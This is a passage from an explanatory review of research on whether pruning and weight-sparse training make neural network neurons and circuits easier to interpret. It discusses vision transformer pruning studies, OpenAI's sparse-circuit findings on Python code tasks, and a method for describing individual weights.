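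Räuker and colleagues cite a more positive result by Li and colleagues, who compressed a convolutional network in 2019 and found the remaining neurons more interpretable. But when compression removes whole neurons, average interpretability can improve even if no remaining neuron changes. If 40 of 100 neurons are interpretable and you delete 30 of the others, the interpretable share rises from 40% to 57%.

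### Scoring neurons by the images that activate them

In a later study, *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) compared three ways of pruning GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the network with the curve detectors. One method removed individual weights, another removed whole channels, and the third removed the inputs that a layer takes from particular channels.

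They used the machine interpretability score, which Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel developed to rate neurons without human judges. A program takes example images that activate a neuron strongly and others that activate it weakly, then measures how closely new images of both kinds resemble the examples. A neuron scores high if the new images that activate it strongly look like the examples that did, so that a person could guess from the examples what will activate it.

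The correlation between the share of weights removed and the average score was 0.092, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This rules out a strong overall trend, but a single correlation across several kinds of pruning could miss a gain from light pruning that heavier pruning reverses.

Some networks scored high even though pruning without retraining had cut their accuracy to about 0.1%, which is what guessing among 1,000 classes achieves. Von Rad and Seuffert explain that if a network's neurons only tell colours apart, you can easily predict what activates each one, but the network is useless for recognising objects. The score doesn't measure what a neuron contributes to the output. It also relies on images that activate the neuron strongly or weakly, so it can miss a second concept that activates it moderately.

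### Separating pruning from the extra training

Researchers usually train a network further after pruning to recover its accuracy, and this training can also change the neurons. Zhang separated the effects of pruning from those of further training in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token collects information for the final classification. The main model, DeiT-III, sorts photographs into the same 1,000 classes as ResNet-50, with 83.7% accuracy.

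Zhang mostly pruned with a method called Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the typical activation of the unit it comes from. For each neuron, Wanda removes the input weights with the smallest products. In a ReLU network, the arbitrary scale of each neuron would not affect which weights Wanda removes, but it would affect which ones magnitude pruning removes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights and then trained the model for two more passes through the training images. Zhang trained some models on the correct labels and others to imitate the original model's outputs (distillation).

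The control is an unpruned copy of the network that gets the same extra training on labels. Any difference between this finetuned dense model and a pruned one must come from pruning. The distilled models need no separate control because training the original to imitate itself would hardly change it.

For each class, Zhang selected the 50 MLP neurons in the last block with the largest estimated effect on that class's score, and measured their discriminability and label entropy. Discriminability is the probability that a random image of the class activates the neuron more than a random image of another class does, or less if the neuron responds less to the class. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation. Label entropy measures how widely a neuron's activation is spread over the classes, and is 0 if the neuron responds to only one.

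| DeiT-III model | Discriminability | Label entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.853 | 3.23 |
| Unpruned, extra training on labels | 0.773 | 3.40 |
| 70% pruned, extra training on labels | 0.791 | 3.39 |
| 90% pruned, extra training on labels | 0.774 | 3.80 |
| 70% pruned, distilled | 0.818 | 3.55 |
| 90% pruned, distilled | 0.739 | 3.86 |

Pruning to 70% left discriminability slightly higher than the extra training alone did, at 0.791 compared with 0.773. Both values are below the original 0.853, so without the control, pruning would seem to have made the neurons less selective. The small gain is not reliable, because pruning lowered discriminability in the distilled models and in a second vision transformer, DeiT-B, even after training on labels.

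At 90% sparsity, the neurons in DeiT-III responded to more classes regardless of how the model recovered from pruning. Half the images in this test come from the class being tested, so even a neuron that responded equally to every image would have a label entropy of only about 4. The neurons' label entropy of 3.80 is close to that, which makes them rather unselective. The model's accuracy had also fallen to about 62%.

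Zhang also trained simple classifiers on only a few neurons each to test whether pruning spreads information about a class over more neurons. In the early blocks, eight-neuron classifiers reached a discriminability of 0.884 in the finetuned dense model, 0.880 after 70% pruning, and 0.857 after 90% pruning. So moderate pruning didn't concentrate class information in fewer neurons or noticeably spread it over more.

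### More modular weights

Pruning did change the overall pattern of connections. If a network consists of groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups, researchers might be able to study one group at a time. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) measures this grouping from the weights alone. A program divides the neurons into groups and calculates what share of each group's total connection strength leads outside it. The sum of these shares is the cut, and a lower cut means a more modular network.

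Even random weights allow some division into groups, and zero weights make it easier. Filan and colleagues therefore compare each network with copies whose weights they shuffled within each layer. Pruned networks with ordinary fully connected layers were often more modular than all 50 of their shuffled copies. In small convolutional networks, pruning gave no such advantage.

The difference can also be very small. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, divided each pruned digit classifier into four groups and called the networks "rather monolithic". The average cut was 2.00, compared with 2.04 for the shuffled copies. Seven of the ten networks were more modular than all 320 of their copies, but about half of an average group's connection strength still led outside it.

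Zhang applied the same idea to the MLP blocks of DeiT-III, with 12 groups per block. The modularity gap is the average cut of the shuffled copies minus the cut of the real weights, so a larger gap means more modular weights. The gap was 0.27 in the original model, 0.54 after 70% pruning and 1.03 after 90%. On average, the share of a group's connection strength leading outside the group was about 2, 4.5 and 9 percentage points lower than in the shuffled copies. Here the extra training made no difference, since the finetuned dense model also had a gap of 0.27.

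Most of the increase at 70% came from the positions of the missing weights. When Zhang kept the zeros in place and shuffled only the remaining weights, the gap was 0.33 instead of 0.54. But this measure uses no images, so it can't show whether a group of neurons has a function that a person could name.

### Circuits with fewer weights and as many nodes

Zhang tested this more directly with class circuits. A class circuit is a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decision on whether an image belongs to one class when every other node is set to its average. The model has 74,160 nodes, which are individual MLP neurons, parts of attention heads, and the channels that components read or write. Zhang extracted circuits for 100 classes, using a training procedure that penalises every node it keeps.

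You can always shrink a circuit by letting it copy the model's decisions less accurately, so Zhang compares circuits at matched fidelity. Zhang measures fidelity with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, because raw agreement can mislead. If a model labels 10 of 100 images "alligator", a circuit that never outputs "alligator" agrees with it 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

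For each class, Zhang used the lowest kappa among the models' circuits as the target for all of them. In the alligator class, the original model's circuit had a kappa of 0.72, and the least faithful circuit from a pruned model had 0.68. Zhang therefore removed nodes from the original model's circuit until its kappa fell to 0.68, which reduced the circuit from 16.7% to 15.8% of all nodes. Zhang also limited how much LayerNorm could amplify the remaining nodes, because this amplification can make pruned circuits look smaller than they are.

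The table gives the averages for the models with extra training on labels. The last column is the share of surviving weights in the circuit multiplied by the share of weights that survived pruning.

| Model | Nodes in circuit | Surviving weights in circuit | Compared with all original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0% | 22.8% | 22.8% |
| 70% pruned | 15.8% | 24.2% | 7.3% |
| 90% pruned | 15.8% | 24.9% | 2.5% |

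The pruned circuits have about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the original ones, but pruning removed weights everywhere, and the circuits contain a slightly larger share of those that were left. A count of connections, like the one Gao and colleagues use, would therefore make pruning look more helpful than it was. Across the four models that Zhang pruned with Wanda, including the distilled ones, the circuits' share of the model's nodes was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger than in the original model, or roughly 420 to 620 nodes on top of about 11,100. Magnitude pruning to 70% added 2.12 points.

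The extra training explains only part of the growth in circuit size. In a separate comparison, extra training enlarged circuits by 0.24 points in the unpruned control, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Pruning didn't separate the classes from one another either. The share of a typical circuit that nearly all classes have in common hardly changed at 70% and rose by about 11% at 90%.

I would not read much into the extra nodes, though, because pruned models are more fragile.

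When Zhang set a random 10% of nodes to their averages, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned models about half, and the 90%-pruned models almost none. The pruned models may therefore need larger circuits simply because they tolerate fewer averaged nodes. When Zhang instead replaced each removed node's activation with its value on another image, circuits were still larger in the 70%-pruned models, but not clearly larger in the 90%-pruned ones. None of Zhang's checks found a clear decrease in circuit size, so the safer conclusion is that pruning did not shrink the circuits.

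### Restoring the weights of one circuit

Comparing circuit sizes is useful only if the circuits contain what each class depends on. To test whether they do, Zhang pruned DeiT-III to 70% without further training, which badly hurt its performance on some classes. Zhang then restored some of the removed weights, choosing only those that connect two nodes of a class's circuit in the original model.

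Accuracy on alligators, which had dropped from 92% to 48%, returned to 92%. Over all 100 classes, restoring the weights in a class's own circuit reversed 93% of the drop in the correct class's log-probability caused by Wanda and 81% of the drop caused by magnitude pruning. The restored weights were only about 4% of those in the model's blocks. Restoring as many weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes reversed at most 42% of the drop.

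Because the circuits might simply contain more of the important weights, Zhang also restored equal numbers of weights inside and outside the circuit, matched by layer and Wanda ranking. Restoring the weights inside undid 94% of the damage, compared with 8% for those outside. This is good evidence that the circuits capture what the model needs for a class, although Zhang tested only the original model's circuits this way, not those of pruned models.

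### Saliency maps and concepts in a pruned classifier

Light pruning may help with explanations that concern the input instead of the neurons, such as saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's output. In the workshop study *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on photographs from ten classes. Removing 70% of the weights lowered its accuracy from 84.2% to 84.0%.

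Pruning concentrated the maps on fewer pixels. Most of this effect came from removing the first 10% or 20% of the weights, depending on how Suwal and colleagues computed the map. They also removed the pixels that a map ranked highest and measured how quickly accuracy fell. A faster fall suggests that the map had found the pixels that matter. One type of map did best at 20% pruning, and the other at 50–70%.

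Zhang's results suggest that the second finding could come from a more fragile network instead of a better map. Pruned vision transformers also lost confidence faster when Zhang deleted pixels in the order a map gave, but they did so when the order was random too. The maps' advantage over a random order shrank from 0.18 in the original model to 0.14 at 70% pruning and 0.01 at 90%. Suwal and colleagues also had no unpruned network with the same retraining for comparison.

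The researchers also looked at concepts, using a method that finds recurring patterns in a layer's activations on pieces of images from one class. For parachutes, the main patterns in the unpruned network showed bright canopies against the sky. From 30% pruning onward, the patterns increasingly mixed parachutes with unrelated textures, water and folds of fabric. At 70%, most patterns were mixed or irrelevant.

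This fits the worry that pruning forces a network to combine concepts, and it happened while accuracy held steady. But Suwal and colleagues judged the patterns by eye, and for only one class. The patterns also combine many neurons, so they don't show whether any single neuron became more polysemantic. Frankle and Bau counted across far more neurons and concepts, and found no comparable loss until they pruned much more heavily.

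### Features in pruned language models

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations by adding up a few patterns from a long learned list. These patterns, called features, are often easier to name than neurons because a concept spread over many neurons can have its own feature.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained such autoencoders on three language models with one or two billion parameters, before and after pruning. They did not train the language models further after pruning. They counted a feature as surviving if the pruned model's autoencoder had a closely matching one. After Wanda removed 30% of the weights, 67% of the features survived in Gemma 3 and 79% in Gemma 2. With magnitude pruning, 52% survived in Gemma 3 and 21% in Gemma 2.

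Rare features survived much better than common ones. After 30% magnitude pruning of Gemma 3, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features depend on weights that many other features share, so pruning is more likely to disturb them. Ablating the best-matched features changed the model's output about as much as ablating the worst-matched ones, with a difference of at most 1.2%, so survival did not indicate importance.

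The survival rates may be high partly because the autoencoders started from the same random weights. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starts, fewer than 4% of the features matched. Because survival rates after pruning were much higher, they conclude that those rates reflect real effects of pruning. But a pruned model's autoencoder should not resemble the original model's autoencoder more closely than a second autoencoder for the original does, unless the pruned model's autoencoder and the one it is compared with had the same starting weights. If they did, some features may match only because training moved them little in either autoencoder. This would be most likely for rare features, which training adjusts less often, so it could also explain part of their apparent advantage.

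A feature can survive pruning without being easy to interpret. Zhang scored the features of DeiT-III directly and found that their discriminability fell from 0.673 in the finetuned dense model to 0.661 after 70% pruning. The features also responded to somewhat more classes after pruning. The autoencoder rebuilt the pruned model's activations less accurately, which may account for some of the difference.

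### Why the surviving neurons can stay the same

Suppose a neuron responds to cat faces through a weight of 2 and to car fronts through a weight of 1.8, and also has 700 tiny weights. Pruning removes the tiny weights and keeps both large ones, so the neuron still responds to cats and cars. The choice of which weights to remove is based on the size of each weight or its contribution, not on whether its input is related to the neuron's other inputs. Further training then lowers the error on the task, but this doesn't require a neuron to have only one meaning.

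Zhang gives a similar explanation. Neither Wanda nor magnitude pruning ranks weights by class, so neither favours neurons or circuits that specialise. Zhang suggests that dense training organises the computation before pruning starts, and that pruning removes weights without reorganising the computation.

Pruned neurons also still have long lists of weights. Each MLP neuron in DeiT-III has 768 inputs. Pruning with Wanda leaves 230 of them at 70% sparsity and 77 at 90%, by which point the model has lost about 20 points of accuracy. Even 77 weights are hard to read when they have no known pattern. These studies therefore provide little evidence about neurons with only a handful of inputs, where the argument for short lists is strongest.

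None of these studies compared each neuron before and after pruning without retraining, which would have been a more direct test. Frankle and Bau compared individual neurons, but only after retraining.

### What pruning still helps with

Räuker and colleagues note that fewer connections make it easier to trace how neurons affect each other, even if each neuron is as hard to interpret as before. The small pruned networks showed this benefit. The more modular weights might help similarly, if someone can show that the groups have separate functions.

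More promising results come from methods that change how a network computes. Zhang cites Golechha and colleagues, who trained convolutional networks to be more modular. The circuits for each class became smaller, but the groups of neurons were no more specialised by class. Yan and colleagues rewrote a language model's trained weights as products of sparse matrices, which creates new units between the old ones. They found smaller circuits at the same fidelity. Sparse training also produces smaller circuits in language models. If Zhang is right about why pruning fails, training DeiT-III with sparse weights from the start should produce simpler circuits than pruning did, but Zhang has not yet tried this.

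## Does training a network to be sparse from the start work better?

Training with sparse weights produces much smaller circuits than ordinary training, and researchers have traced a few of them by hand. There is less evidence that individual neurons become easier to interpret. Most of what we know comes from work by Gao and colleagues, released by OpenAI in November 2025 and presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

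Unlike pruning, sparse training makes weights scarce while the network is still learning, so the shortage can affect how it organises the computation.

### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They learn to continue Python code that larger OpenAI models generated for training. Most have 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix, a fixed share that can be as small as 1 in 1,000, and sets the rest to zero.

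Suppose a matrix has four weights and only two can be nonzero. They are 0.90, 0.05, 0 and 0, and the next training step changes them to 0.89, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.06. The procedure keeps 0.89 and 0.06 and zeroes the rest, so a new connection replaces an old one. A zeroed weight can return at any step, but only if that step alone makes it larger than one of the previously kept weights.

The models start out dense, and the share of nonzero weights falls steadily from 100% to its target over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. This resembles gradual pruning, but the set of nonzero weights can keep changing until training ends, whereas the lottery-ticket procedure removes weights permanently. The models also do much of their learning at the final sparsity. Gao and colleagues did not test which of these differences matters more.

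They made several other changes to keep the models readable:

- They replaced LayerNorm with a simpler version that only rescales. Ordinary LayerNorm also subtracts the average over all channels, which would turn zeros into other numbers.
- They gave each attention head only 16 channels, which seemed to make the heads more monosemantic.
- They added a dense table that adjusts the score of every possible next token according to the current one. With 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries, more than some of the models have nonzero weights. But each entry has an obvious meaning, and the table saves the sparse weights from having to memorise which tokens often follow each other.
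- They stopped the procedure from leaving any neuron with fewer than four weights, so that fewer neurons would go permanently silent. They are not sure they would do this again, because it raises the loss and may keep useless neurons alive.

The limit on activations works in a similar way. It keeps only the quarter that are largest in size at each node location.

### Twenty choices between two tokens

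Here are six of the 20 tasks that Gao and colleagues use to measure interpretability:

| The model chooses between | What determines the answer |
|---|---|
| `')` and `")` | which kind of quotation mark opened the string |
| `]` and `]]` | whether the list is inside another list |
| `.add` and `+=` | whether the variable is a set or a string |
| `in` and `:` | whether the loop is a "for" or a "while" loop |
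| `'r'` and `'w'` | whether the file's name suggests reading or writing |
| `enumerate` and `range` | whether the loop has one variable or two |

The examples come in pairs with opposite answers, so a circuit can't do well by always preferring one answer. In the first task, the two prompts in a pair differ only in the opening quotation mark.

A circuit performs a task well enough if its loss is 0.15. This corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%, while guessing between two tokens gives a loss of 0.69.

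### Finding the smallest circuit

The search gives each node a number between −1 and 1, called its mask. If the mask is positive, the node stays in the circuit and works normally. Otherwise, the search mean-ablates the node, replacing its activation with its average over the training data. Training adjusts only the masks, not the model's weights, to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node that stays.

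Each mask switches suddenly at zero, so changing one from 0.3 to 0.29 has no effect, and training gets no signal about which direction is better. The search therefore treats the switch as a smooth curve when it calculates how to adjust the masks. Afterwards, it finds the number of nodes that gives a loss of exactly 0.15. It also rescales and shifts the circuit's output scores, because they are often over- or underconfident. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this last step is justified in general.

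The method needs a lot of tuning. The search ran 256 times with different settings for each combination of model and task, and the early attempts were usually poor. The learned masks gave much smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the loss. A circuit's measured size is therefore an upper limit, since a better search might find a smaller one.

A single set of masks applies to every prompt in a task and every token in a prompt. In their summary, Gao and colleagues describe the circuits as global and independent of the data point. A circuit that worked for only one prompt would be easier to find but would explain less.

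An alternative to mean ablation is to give the removed nodes their activations on the other prompt in the pair. This made good scores easier to get, but it can hide part of the computation. For example, in the task with sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. The removed nodes would still carry that name, so the circuit would not need the nodes that copy it.

### Sixteen times fewer connections

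Gao and colleagues found the 16-fold difference in average circuit size, which held at any given task loss, by comparing a sparse model with a dense one that predicts code equally well. Matching the models by loss matters because a worse model might have smaller circuits simply by doing less.

The average is a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very large circuits. If three circuits have 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, their geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 370.

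A smaller edge count here doesn't necessarily mean fewer nodes, just as circuits in Zhang's pruned vision transformers lost most of their edges but no nodes. If 20 neurons each connect to the same 20 channels in a dense model, the circuit has 400 edges. A sparse model could connect the same nodes with only 25 edges, which would make the circuit 16 times smaller by this measure. Gao and colleagues report this comparison only in edges, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from using fewer nodes.

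The sparse model is also probably much wider than the dense one, because sparse models need far more computation to reach the same loss. Width may account for part of the difference, although Korznikov and colleagues found that width alone made the neurons in their networks only slightly easier to interpret.

Gao and colleagues also found that each circuit is necessary for its task. Removing it made performance on that task much worse, even though it contains only a tiny share of the nodes. Gao and colleagues do not report how this affected the other 19 tasks, which would show how separate the circuits are. An independent replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but questioned whether the extracted circuits match the model's own computation.

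They also changed the sparsity, width and amount of training separately:

| Change | Loss on code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same width | higher | smaller |
| Greater width, same number of nonzero weights | lower | smaller |
| More training data | lower | generally larger |

The last row is a warning against assuming that a better-trained sparse model will also be more readable.

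### Sparse weights and sparse activations

Since the models have limits on both weights and activations, either limit could be making the circuits smaller. Gao and colleagues do not specify whether the dense model in the 16-fold comparison had the same limit on activations. If it didn't, the comparison can't separate the two effects.

Another experiment varied the number of nonzero weights, the total number of weights and the share of active units one at a time. With the activation limit fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller, so sparse weights have an effect of their own, but it also raised the loss. A moderate limit on activations also gave smaller circuits for the same loss, but a very strict limit made the trade-off between circuit size and loss worse again.

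Making weights sparse also makes activations sparser, without directly requiring them to be. The values in the residual stream are rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measure their sparsity with kurtosis, which is high when a channel is usually near its average and occasionally far from it. A channel that is always 1 or −1, equally often, has a kurtosis of 1. If it is zero 99% of the time and otherwise 1 or −1 equally often, its kurtosis is 100. Kurtosis rose as they reduced the number of nonzero weights and as they widened the model.

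This makes it hard to credit either kind of sparsity alone. Sparse weights might make circuits smaller partly because they make activations sparser. Gao and colleagues also say that sparse weights let them leave more units active before features became polysemantic, so each kind of sparsity seems to reduce the need for the other. But these experiments measured circuit sizes and did not score individual neurons, which Korznikov and colleagues did.

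### How a model closes a string

Circuit size is only a proxy for how well a person can understand a circuit, so Gao and colleagues also worked through three circuits by hand. The simplest one closes strings with the matching quotation mark. For example, after `print("hello`, where `("` is a single token, the next token should be `")` rather than `')`.

Gao and colleagues drew the whole circuit, which works in four steps:

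1. When the model reads the opening token, two residual channels, numbers 205 and 207, record whether it contains a single or a double quotation mark.
2. In the first MLP block, neurons 863 and 2790 read these channels. One neuron detects double quotation marks and the other detects single ones. Both write to channel 985, which becomes positive for either kind, and to channel 460, which becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
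3. In layer 10, an attention head uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value. The last token's query is always the same positive number, so the head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the last token.
4. The result goes to channel 83, and the model uses its sign to choose the closing mark.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the query is 4 and the key is 2 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere. The scores, query times key, are 8 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere. Attention turns scores into shares by raising e (about 2.718) to each score, which gives about 2,981 for the opening mark and 1 for every other token, and dividing each result by the total. Even with 255 other tokens, which is about as many as most of these models can handle, the opening mark receives 92% of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other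 values are zero, channel 83 gets 0.92 or −0.92, almost regardless of the text inside the string.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Channels 985 and 460 count as two nodes each, since one component writes to them and another reads from them:

| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Channels 205 and 207, read by the MLP neurons | 2 | 2 |
| The two MLP neurons, writing to channels 985 and 460 | 2 | 4 |
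| Channels 985 and 460 as the MLP writes to them | 2 | – |
| Channels 985 and 460 as the attention head reads them | 2 | 2 |
| Query, key and value, with the value writing to channel 83 | 3 | 1 |
| Channel 83 | 1 | – |

Gao and colleagues say they are confident that the model closes strings this way on their task. They also tested whether the query can be treated as a constant on all the training data. Fixing it raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, about 18% of the 0.000147 increase from setting it to zero. Treating the query as a constant is therefore a good approximation, but not an exact one.

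The circuit's two neurons, query-key channel and value channel have 41 edges in all, only 9 of which belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues think 41 is few enough that someone could have found the circuit by following the weights, without having a task in mind. Following the weights would be much closer to how one reads a tiny network than searching for the nodes that a chosen task needs.

Some of the nodes also keep the same meaning outside the task. Across all the training data, the node that writes to channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings, and near zero outside strings. Gao and colleagues picked this node as an especially clear example, and some of the others are less clear.

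### How a model counts brackets

The second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with `]` or `]]`. It uses an average rather than a running count of opening brackets minus closing brackets, as a person might keep.

The opening bracket `[` has its own pattern in three residual channels. A value channel in layer 2 adds these channels up, so it is active on every opening bracket. The attention head that contains it has a query close to zero and the same key at every token, so it attends equally to all the tokens so far. The head therefore averages the value channel over those tokens and writes the result to channel 1249. This average measures the share of tokens that are opening brackets, though Gao and colleagues call it the nesting depth.

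The model then turns this average into a choice between two answers. A head in layer 4 uses the average as a query and compares it with an attention sink, which is an extra score that belongs to no token. Attention that goes to the sink adds nothing to the output. Nearly all the attention goes to the sink when the average is low, but when the average is high, most of the attention goes to real tokens and the head writes a signal that the list is nested.

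The table shows this with invented numbers. The detector is 1 on each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. In the second head, each token's score is 50 times the average, and the sink's score is 10. The model answers `]]` if more than half the attention goes to real tokens.

| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Attention on real tokens | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 6% | `]`, correct |
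| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 91% | `]]`, correct |
| Simple list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 69% | `]]`, wrong |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 2% | `]`, wrong |

The last two rows are failures that you could predict from the circuit, and Gao and colleagues found both in the complete model, not just in the extracted circuit. When they put a comment with an unmatched opening bracket before a simple list, the model closed the list with two brackets. They also tested nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the activation of channel 1249 fell and the model became less likely to give the right answer, until it closed the list with a single bracket.

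Predicting mistakes on new inputs is strong evidence for the explanation, but ARC's prediction for its two-neuron network was more exact because it also gave the error rate.

Dense models of similar capability also made mistakes on long lists, so the weakness isn't specific to sparse training. The dense models may not have the same circuit, since any method that averages over the context could have this problem. But studying the sparse model led the researchers to a mistake in dense models that they might not otherwise have looked for.

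The published diagram of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, which makes it look simpler than the one for strings. But the channels in it have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The diagram also leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 edges.

Gao and colleagues left these parts out because they seemed redundant. For example, layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, in a pattern that closely follows what layer 2 writes, so they removed the layer 3 part and scaled up the layer 2 part to compensate. They checked this on the full training data by replacing layer 3's contribution with a fixed multiple of layer 2's plus a constant. This raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. A similar replacement for the MLP neurons raised it by 0.000058, compared with 0.000269. In both cases,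 roughly a fifth of the increase in loss remained, so the omitted parts seem to do more than repeat what the diagram shows. Gao and colleagues warn that careless rescaling can hide superposition.

They are "reasonably confident" in this explanation, but think it would be difficult to trace the circuit without knowing the task.

### How a model remembers a variable's type

In the third task, the code sets a variable, `current`, to either an empty set (`current = set()`) or an empty string (`current = ""`). Several lines later, `current` appears again, and the model must continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

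The token that reveals the type comes after the variable's name, so attending to the earlier `current` would not be enough. The model appears to solve this in two steps. At `set()` or `""`, a head in layer 4 copies the variable's name into that token's residual stream, where it works as a label. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 attends to the token with the matching label and copies the type from there to the later `current`.

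Gao and colleagues describe this only as what they believe the model does, and they do not give each channel a separate meaning. The circuit uses seven attention channels across the two heads:

| Circuit | Edges of its main components | Could someone trace it without knowing the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 41 | probably |
| Counting brackets | 283, plus 1,217 for the omitted parts | probably not |
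| Tracking a variable's type | 100 | perhaps not |

The answers in the last column are the researchers' estimates, since nobody had tried. The model they used for brackets and variables has about 400 million weights, counting the zeros, according to OpenAI's download page, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

### How typical these circuits are

Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits, which come from two models, because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day, including removing unnecessary nodes that the automatic search had left and testing the descriptions by changing activations.

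Most of the circuits are probably much larger than the string circuit, which has 9 edges. In the main comparison of sparse models, Gao and colleagues plot average circuit sizes on a scale from about 500 to 4,000 edges. Cleaning up the circuits by hand would reduce these numbers, and the settings vary between experiments, but hundreds of edges is still far more than 9. The lead author's claim that the circuits are often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard may therefore apply only to the easier tasks. The 20 tasks also cover only a small part of what the models can do, and OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation are still uninterpreted.

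Even a small circuit can contain nodes that are hard to describe, because the size of an activation may matter as well as whether the node is on. For example, the bracket channel has different levels for tokens outside a list, inside a simple list and inside a nested list, so "active inside lists" would be an incomplete description. Activations in some attention channels grow steadily through the text, which lets the model attend more to recent tokens.

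To see how common this is, Gao and colleagues forced every node in each circuit to take one of only two values. If a node's two values were 0 and 3, any activation below 1.5 would become 0 and anything else would become 3. They chose each node's values to harm performance as little as possible. The average task loss rose from 0.15 to roughly 0.25–0.5, depending on the model. This is still better than guessing, and performance on some tasks dropped little, but many circuits clearly relied on more than whether each node was on or off.

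Wider models generally did better on this test, but at a fixed width, models with fewer nonzero weights did worse. So sparser weights made circuits smaller but made their nodes harder to describe as simply on or off. This may be because a model with few connections can use fewer of them by storing several levels in one channel instead of using a separate channel for each. However, the results were noisy, and a node with three clear levels can still be easy to understand.

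Gao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about ordinary units. They looked at the code that activated a random sample of residual channels most and least, and judged the channels "somewhat interpretable". They removed dead nodes before sampling, and they note that models this small are unlikely to represent very complex concepts. They did not show a matching sample from a dense model, so it is unclear how much of the interpretability comes from sparse weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* compares sparse and dense models, but it examines single weights instead of neurons.

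## Can a single connection be given a meaning?

Gao and colleagues chose a task, then explained what the nine connections in their string circuit do in it. Their explanation doesn't cover what those connections do when the model is working on something else. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim instead pick a nonzero weight at random and look for the places in ordinary text where it matters. They count the weight as interpretable if a short description predicts those places.

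### Finding where a weight matters

Even a sparse transformer has tens of thousands of nonzero weights, so the analysis is fully automated. A program runs the model over a body of text twice, once normally and once with one chosen weight set to zero. At every position, it compares the two predictions for the next token using the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical.

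The program collects the positions with the largest differences, enough to cover 90% of the total. It passes them to a language model, along with up to eight tokens on either side of each. The language model writes a short Python function that returns true or false for any position in a text, for example by checking whether the current token is a digit. The program collects 100 of these functions and keeps the one with the highest score.

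To score a test, the program removes the weight everywhere except where the test is true. If the test is good, the loss should stay about normal. The program then does the reverse and keeps the weight only where the test is false, which should be as harmful as removing it completely. If D is the increase in loss from removing the weight everywhere, then:

- recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only where the test is true − normal loss) / D
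- inverse = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only where the test is false − normal loss) / D
- score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

A weight passes if its best test scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions. Without this cap, a test that is always true would get a perfect score.

The table uses invented numbers for a weight that matters mostly on the tokens `for` and `while`. Removing the weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.3000 to 2.3010.

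| Test is true if the token is | Share of positions | Loss, weight kept where true | Loss, weight kept where false | Recovery | Inverse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `for` or `while` | 1% | 2.3001 | 2.3009 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| `for` | 0.6% | 2.3004 | 2.3006 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| in lowercase letters | 45% | 2.3000 | 2.3010 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| anything | 100% | 2.3000 | 2.3010 | 1 | 0 | excluded |

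The second test fails because it misses `while`. The third is nearly useless as a description, but it passes, and the program would select it over the first because it scores higher.

The inverse adds little to recovery, because the two add up to about 1 in every row. Each part of the weight's effect occurs either where the test is true or where it is false, so the sum can differ from 1 only if removing the weight in one place changes its effect in another. In three of the paper's examples, recovery and inverse are 0.94 and 0.07, 0.34 and 0.65, and 0.27 and 0.73. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the inverse as a guard against tests that are too broad, but only the cap limits how broad a test can be. The same rules apply to dense models, so this casts more doubt on calling connections "interpretable" than on the comparison between sparse and dense models.

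### How many weights pass

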